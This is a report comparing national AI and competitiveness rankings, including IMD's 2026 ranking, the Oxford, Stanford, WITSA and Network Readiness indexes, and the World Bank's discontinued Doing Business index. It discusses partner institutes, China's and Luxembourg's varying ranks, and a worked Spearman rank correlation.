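### What the TMA asked of the government

In November the TMA called for faster improvement in rules and public confidence. It had made more detailed requests in June, after Thailand came 26th in IMD's main competitiveness ranking. In *“TMA” ชี้ไทยยังเปราะบาง แม้การแข่งขันขยับขึ้นอันดับ 26 ของโลก* (2026), TMA president Teeranun Srihong argues that Thailand has known about its problems for a decade and failed to act on them. He asks for higher productivity, better teaching of English, science and technology, and practical support for AI skills and investment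 instead of more plans. He also wants greater transparency and simpler legal procedures, to win foreign investors' confidence.

Teeranun attributes Thailand's seven-place fall on technological infrastructure to a change in what IMD measures. In the main ranking, IMD replaced a question about digital skills with one about AI skills, and a question about digital transformation with one about AI adoption.

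### Luxembourg's results and the Chamber's argument

Luxembourg ranks 14th on governance, but 40th for capital and AI investment and 46th for research infrastructure, according to Le Quotidien's *Intelligence artificielle : le Luxembourg perd du terrain* (2026). Overall, it trails its neighbours Germany (18th), France (21st) and Belgium (29th). It fell on every factor except technology and infrastructure, where it held steady. Its published 2025 rank was 27th (Chronicle.lu, 2025), but the new method may account for some or all of the five places it has lost since.

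Luxembourg ranks 40th for capital even though it is a financial centre. The Chambre de Commerce's *IMD World Competitiveness Yearbook 2026* (2026), a commentary on IMD's main ranking, helps to explain why. Luxembourg has the most bank assets in the world relative to GDP, but it ranks 60th for how well banks support businesses, 53rd for companies' access to credit and 45th for venture capital. Much of the financial sector serves investment funds and foreign clients, so its size is of limited help to a local company that wants to buy or develop AI.

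The Chamber sees a "persistent contrast" between Luxembourg's favourable rules and institutions and its companies' limited use of digital technology and AI. The executive survey supports this view. In June, Luxembourg ranked 47th for companies' use of AI, 49th for employees' AI skills and 38th for companies' investment in AI compared with foreign competitors.

Official statistics contradict it, at least in its simplest form. According to the Luxembourg government's *Report on the state of progress of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), 33.6% of companies in Luxembourg use AI, against 20.0% in the EU as a whole. Saudi Arabia's rate is almost the same, at 33.1%, yet it ranks fourth for companies' adoption of AI, about 40 places above Luxembourg. The two official surveys may define AI use differently, but such a large gap between countries with similar rates suggests that their executives apply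 different standards.

The Chamber could still be right that companies use AI superficially. The European Commission's *Digital Decade Short Country Report 2026* (2026) finds Luxembourg strong on AI but behind on cloud services, data analytics and basic digital skills. A company can give its staff a chatbot without any of these, but it needs them to predict demand from its own sales records. Delano's *AI* (2025) reports that the Chamber's director general, Carlo Thelen, and its senior economist, Sidonie Paris, acknowledged that actual use was hard to measure and varied with company size.

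The Chamber says that companies need data, skilled staff, a secure digital environment and clear rules before technology can make them more productive, and that AI will keep spreading only if the public trusts it. Le Quotidien does not report the Chamber asking for any specific law or budget.

### What partner institutes do

Partner institutes supply statistics and help with the survey. They also announce the results in their own countries and can explain a surprising figure. IMD works with them to offer reports and other services on competitiveness (IMD, 2025).

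Partners have considerable influence over what the public learns because they announce the results. For the main ranking, IMD (2026) gives away a summary and sells the complete yearbook, so most people see only the results that a partner or a newspaper selects. The TMA's selection was fair because it included all of Thailand's factor and sub-factor ranks, most of which were mediocre or poor. Saudi coverage listed 12 high ranks but left out the overall rank.

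Both the TMA and the Chamber stand to gain from the policies they recommend. The TMA represents managers and offers them training, so it would benefit from public support for AI skills. Its members would benefit from investment incentives and simpler procedures. The Chamber represents Luxembourg's companies, which must belong to it by law. In its June commentary, it criticises high taxes and labour costs, citing Luxembourg's 70th place for the pay of highly skilled staff. IMD counts high pay as a disadvantage because it is a cost to employers, although it benefits the employees who earn it.

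A recommendation can serve a partner's interests and still be right. Less corruption, for example, would help most Thais, not only managers. A partner's interests are more likely to affect which weaknesses it treats as urgent. Luxembourg ranks 47th for companies' ability to correct bias in AI algorithms. Companies would have to pay to fix that problem, and the Chamber asks only for close attention to the result in future editions.

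Partners' interests could also affect the survey. A business association can use low marks to argue for reform, while a partner ministry, as in Bahrain and Jordan, would rather announce high ones. There is no evidence that either kind of partner has steered the answers. IMD could ease this suspicion by publishing how each partner recruits respondents and which industries the respondents come from.

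The Chamber has also helped people look critically at rankings by developing LuxRank with the University of Luxembourg. The tool tracks the country's positions in international rankings and directs users to the data and methods behind them.

### Whether governments respond

Thailand's government aimed to reach the top 30 of IMD's digital ranking by 2026, according to Bangkok Post's *Thailand strives for digital competitiveness*. Officials linked this target to more use of cloud services, tablets for students and AI regulation. IMD replaced the ranking before the deadline, so it is impossible to know exactly how far Thailand fell short. The target shows that officials cared about the ranking, but they might have bought the tablets even without the target.

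In Luxembourg, a poor result in another AI index led to a discussion in parliament. A paper from the Chambre des Députés (2026) argues that the country's recent AI strategy had probably not yet affected its rank, because such indexes rely on data from earlier years. The delay is real, although a government can cite it to explain any bad result. It also weakens the incentive to reform, since the minister who funds a programme may leave office before the rank improves.

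The best evidence that rankings change policy comes from the World Bank's Doing Business index, which rated how easy regulations made it to run a company. Its last edition covered 190 economies. Lawyers, accountants and other specialists reported the steps, time and cost required for standard cases, such as registering a small company in the economy's largest city.

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed their business regulations in response to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. The researchers also studied India, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted a place in the top 50 and several ministries worked together to raise the country's score. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Governments may have planned some of these reforms already, but the statistics and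 the records of what officials did together make it hard to believe that the ranking had no effect.

Other research casts doubt on what the reforms achieved. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the legally required times in Doing Business with the times companies reported for the same procedures, and found that the official times were a poor guide to what companies experienced. Where enforcement is weak, a well-connected company may get a permit in days while another waits for months. A government could therefore climb the ranking by shortening a procedure on paper.

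Changes of method could also make a country appear to have reformed. Sandefur and Wadhwa (2018), at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, recalculated India's results with a consistent method and found that most of its recent rise disappeared.

### Why the World Bank ended Doing Business

The Bank suspended the index in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities in the data. Its review found problems with the figures for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Without the irregularities, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th, and Saudi Arabia 63rd instead of 62nd.

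The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and reported in September 2021 that senior leaders had pressured staff over China's data while the Bank was negotiating a capital increase and wanted China's support. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive during the negotiations, rejected the findings about her. The Bank ended Doing Business the same month the report came out. Its successor, Business Ready, does not combine its results into an overall rank.

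### How IMD's ranking compares

| | Doing Business | IMD's 2026 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One overall rank per economy | One overall rank per economy |
| Publisher | A bank that its member governments own and borrow from | A business school |
| Main data | Specialists' reports on a standard case | Statistics (two thirds) and executives' opinions (one third) |
| Effect of one legal change | Sometimes large | Usually small |

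The most important similarity is that both publishers give each economy a single rank. Newspapers can use it as a headline and politicians can use it as a target, which encourages both to treat small differences as important. Both publishers also changed their methods in ways that moved economies several places, although IMD, to its credit, recalculated the results for earlier years.

IMD has less reason than the Bank to please a particular government, because it does not lend to governments or depend on them for capital. But it does have commercial interests. An outside panel that reviewed Doing Business for the Bank in 2021 recommended that the Bank stop selling governments advice on how to improve their scores. The same concern would apply to IMD if it sold such advice to the governments it ranks.

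IMD's statistics would also be harder to alter unnoticed, since many come from other organisations that publish them. The survey is harder to check because outsiders cannot see the individual answers.

Governments can do less to raise their place in IMD's ranking by changing a law than they could in Doing Business. There, the minimum capital required of a new company made up a quarter of one of ten equally weighted topics, or 2.5% of the total score, and a parliament could abolish the requirement in one vote. The average indicator in IMD's ranking counts for 1.14% of the total, and most indicators measure things that no parliament controls directly, such as companies' agility. The number of AI laws is a minor exception.

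This makes IMD's ranking harder to manipulate and probably less effective at prompting a particular reform. A Thai minister who wants to improve on 59th place for public leadership cannot tell from the rank which law to change. The ranking is more likely to affect which problems politicians discuss, and the choices of the TMA and the Chamber matter a great deal to that.

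## The same economies in other AI and digital rankings

Other organisations also compare countries on AI and digital technology, and their results for some economies differ widely from IMD's. China, for example, is second in one index and 24th in another.

| Index | What it measures | Main data | Adjustment for population |
|---|---|---|---|
| WITSA Global AI Index 2026 | What an economy has built for AI (105 economies, 83 indicators) | More than 30 outside sources, including UN agencies and opinion polls | Yes, or for GDP or employment |
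| Network Readiness Index 2025 | Access to digital technology, its use and its effects (127 economies, 53 indicators) | Mostly statistics from international organisations | Mostly, through shares and rates |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public (195 countries, 69 indicators) | Government documents and published statistics | Apparently only in part |
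| Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025 | The strength of AI research, business and policy (36 countries) | Papers, patents, private investment, LinkedIn profiles, lists of supercomputers | Separate rankings for totals and per person |

WITSA, the World Innovation, Technology and Services Alliance, is a federation of technology industry associations. Its index has seven pillars: infrastructure, talent, entrepreneurship, use cases, data, policy and investments. According to *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026), WITSA gives each economy a score but deliberately publishes no overall ranking. It reports that Singapore's infrastructure falls below the average of the 26 best economies. IMD puts Singapore in the top five on technology and infrastructure, but that factor also covers capital and research.

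The Network Readiness Index has four pillars: technology, people, governance and impact. Impact covers the economy, quality of life and progress towards the UN's development goals, so the index partly measures how developed a country is. Portulans Institute reports that the United States ranks first overall but 16th on impact.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Until 2024 the index assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) broadened its scope to everything a government can do to make AI useful to the public, from funding research to managing job losses. Singapore scores almost as high as China on AI infrastructure, so the index almost certainly doesn't use only national totals.

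Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, produces the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest release, which uses data up to 2024. For each indicator, Stanford HAI gives the highest country 100 and the lowest 0, and places the others in proportion. It then takes a weighted average of these scores. Experts chose the default weights, but users can replace them with their own.

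### Where the eight economies rank

| Economy | IMD 2026 | Network Readiness Index 2025 | Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Stanford 2025, totals | Stanford 2025, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Singapore | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| China | 7 | 24 | 8 | 2 | Outside top 3 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 9 | 26 | Outside top 10 | Outside top 3 |
| South Korea | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Outside top 3 |
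| Saudi Arabia | 12 or lower | Outside top 10 | 15 | Outside top 10 | Outside top 3 |
| Luxembourg | 32 | Outside top 10 | 33 | Outside top 10 | 1 |
| Thailand | 43 | 44 | 34 | Outside top 10 | Outside top 3 |

The Stanford places come from Ullah's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*. The lists differ in length, so the same place is not equivalent across them. Luxembourg is 32nd of 70 economies in the IMD ranking, close to the middle, and 33rd of 195 in the Oxford list, within the top fifth.

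Some differences in rank reflect score gaps too small to need an explanation. In the Network Readiness Index, only 0.74 points separate second place from sixth. In Stanford's ranking by totals, the United States has 78.60 points and China 36.95, while South Korea, in fourth place, has 17.24 and Canada, in tenth, has 15.56. Singapore, in sixth, is therefore almost tied with South Korea, but both are far behind China.

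### Why China's place varies so much

The choice between totals and per-person figures affects the rankings most. The next table shows venture capital invested in AI start-ups from 2012 to 2024. The totals are OECD figures that Haag (2025) compiled for the US Federal Reserve in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*. The other two columns divide the totals by each economy's approximate population and GDP in 2024.

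| | Total, billions of dollars | Per person | Relative to one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 598 | $1,760 | 2.0% |
| China | 276 | $200 | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 39 | $570 | 1.1% |
| Canada | 20 | $480 | 0.9% |

China is second by total and last per person. It is also second relative to GDP, because its GDP per person is much lower than that of the other three. IMD divides R&D spending by GDP, which favors China more than dividing by population would. That may be one reason China does better in the 2026 ranking than in the Network Readiness Index. It is still the only middle-income economy in that index's top 25.

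China's rank also depends on whether an index measures how much AI a country produces or how much it uses. According to Iida and colleagues, China published as much AI research in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. Research output counts directly toward a country's score in Stanford's index. But research and equipment do not guarantee use. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused.

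Private surveys and official statistics give very different figures for AI use. A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found AI adoption of 89% in China and 53% in the United States. The US Census Bureau's figure for American businesses was 9.4%, and Haag's comparison has no official figure for China. Private surveys tend to include too many large companies, which adopt AI earlier, and they define adoption in different ways. An index based on these surveys would put China near the top for use, while one based only on official statistics would have to estimate China's figure or leave it out.

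Missing information probably costs China most in the Oxford index. The following are its scores on the six pillars, out of 100:

| Pillar | China | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 92.5 | 92.5 | 96.0 |
| AI infrastructure | 78.4 | 91.8 | 68.2 |
| Governance | 91.1 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
| Public sector adoption | 49.0 | 92.9 | 79.2 |
| Development and diffusion | 74.7 | 88.2 | 65.9 |
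| Resilience | 77.3 | 78.3 | 82.7 |

China ranks second on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, but more than 90 countries score higher on public sector adoption, including Bangladesh (82.8) and Uganda (70.8). IMD, by contrast, names state deployment as China's particular strength. Iida and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have little access to data on what the Chinese government has deployed, and they think China's eighth place is too low.

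If China had South Korea's score for public sector adoption, its unweighted average across the six pillars would rise from 77.2 to 82.2, the third highest after the United States and France. This average is only a rough guide to China's overall rank, because Oxford Insights does not seem to weight the pillars equally. Denmark, for example, has a higher average than Germany but ranks five places lower.

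China's changes in rank over time are also hard to interpret. It rose from 23rd to eighth in the Oxford index between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but Oxford Insights changed the index's question and framework at the same time. It fell seven places in the 2025 Network Readiness Index, and Portulans Institute warns that changes in its model and in the available data can affect such comparisons.

### Regulation, strategy and small populations

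Switzerland ranks 26th in the Oxford index mainly because it scores only 39 on policy capacity, against 88 for Thailand and 92 for Saudi Arabia. Countries score well on this pillar if they have a clear national vision for AI with resources behind it. Switzerland has preferred to adapt existing laws and policies, which probably explains its low score. If it scored 96 on this pillar, as South Korea does, its unweighted average across the pillars would be roughly the 15th highest.

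On the Oxford index's governance pillar, however, Switzerland scores 89.2, the 15th-highest of 195, while IMD ranks it 31st of 70 in digital and AI governance. IMD counts AI policies passed into law, whereas Iida and colleagues also give credit in the Oxford index for non-binding measures that serve the same goals. A country that governs AI through general laws and voluntary commitments therefore does better on governance in the Oxford index, though it may lose more than it gains if it has no national strategy.

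Luxembourg has the largest gap in the table, ranking first in Stanford's per-person ranking and 32nd in IMD's. With fewer than 700,000 inhabitants, it needs only a few well-funded AI companies to reach a high figure per person. Nearly half of its workforce also commutes from neighbouring countries, so dividing what companies produce by the number of residents makes Luxembourg look stronger than it is. Managers in Luxembourg rate their companies' use of AI poorly in IMD's executive survey, which lowers the country's IMD rank.

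### Measuring agreement with a rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation expresses how similar two orders are in one number. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

**ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

Here n is the number of economies, d is the difference between an economy's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones.

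The Oxford index is the best choice for the calculation because it ranks all eight economies. They first have to be re-ranked from 1 to 8 because the original lists differ in length. Saudi Arabia's overall IMD rank is uncertain, so the calculation assumes it ranks between South Korea and Luxembourg. This is plausible because it placed 22nd in the ranking published in 2025.

| Economy | IMD order | Oxford order | d | d² |
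|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Thailand | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 16 |

The result is ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.81. ρ would be 0.76 if Saudi Arabia ranked between Luxembourg and Thailand, and 0.69 if it ranked below Thailand.

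Two random orders of eight economies would agree this well only about 1% of the time, but close agreement is unsurprising because the eight range from first place to 43rd, and almost any sensible index would put the United States above Thailand. For the five of these economies in IMD's top ten, the correlation is 0.40, which random orders would match or exceed about a quarter of the time. The two indexes therefore agree on which economies are strong and middling, but much less on the order among the strong ones.

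South Korea accounts for 9 of the 16 points in the total. The correlation for the other seven economies is 0.96. The version of the Oxford index published in December 2025 contained incorrect scores and put China sixth, Singapore seventh and South Korea eighth, as Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*. The corrected version of January 2026 put South Korea fifth and China eighth. If the other five economies kept their order, the December places would have given a correlation of 0.90.

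### Why agreement can be weak confirmation

Two indexes that use the same data will agree even if the data are wrong. If two indexes weighted their indicators equally and had half of them in common, their scores would still have a correlation of about 0.5 if every figure were a random number.

IMD and Stanford both use Quid's figures for private investment in AI. Those figures are a poor guide to investment in China, where funds run by local governments have put about $184 billion into AI-related companies over the past decade, according to Haag. If both indexes underrate Chinese investment for this reason, their agreement makes a shared error look like an accurate result.

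The Top500 list of supercomputers causes a similar problem. Stanford's index and WITSA's *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026) both use the list, to which China stopped reporting its machines in 2023. Both indexes also use data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and from the research group Epoch AI.

Some indexes use others as sources. WITSA names Oxford Insights among its sources, and IMD uses the Network Readiness Index as an indicator. IMD may also use the Oxford index. One of IMD's new indicators is an "AI readiness index" on which South Korea ranks eighth, the same place as in the Oxford version of December 2025. This could be a coincidence, but if it is not, the 2026 ranking includes figures that Oxford Insights has since corrected. A single indicator carries only about 1% of IMD's total, so using another index as an indicator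 cannot explain a correlation of 0.81. Statistics shared by both indexes could explain much more of it.

IMD places Saudi Arabia fifth for citizens' trust in AI. WITSA, using public polls by Ipsos and Gallup, also finds unusually high trust in AI there, as well as in China, India, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. WITSA's result supports IMD's if IMD's figure comes from its executive survey, because the respondents would be different, but it adds almost nothing if IMD also took its figure from Ipsos.

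### When two indexes that disagree can both be right

China can be second in Stanford's ranking and 24th in the Network Readiness Index without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Stanford ranks countries by totals, which suits a chip company that wants to hire several thousand AI engineers in one country better than a per-person ranking would. The Network Readiness Index comes closer to measuring how widely people use digital technology, which is more useful to a retailer wondering whether ordinary shoppers will use an AI assistant.

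The disagreement over the Chinese public sector is harder to reconcile. IMD and Oxford Insights may define adoption somewhat differently, but the Chinese government is unlikely to be both unusually active in deploying AI and less advanced than more than 90 others. Researchers could test this by taking the same services in each country, such as tax offices and public hospitals, and counting how many use AI and for which tasks.
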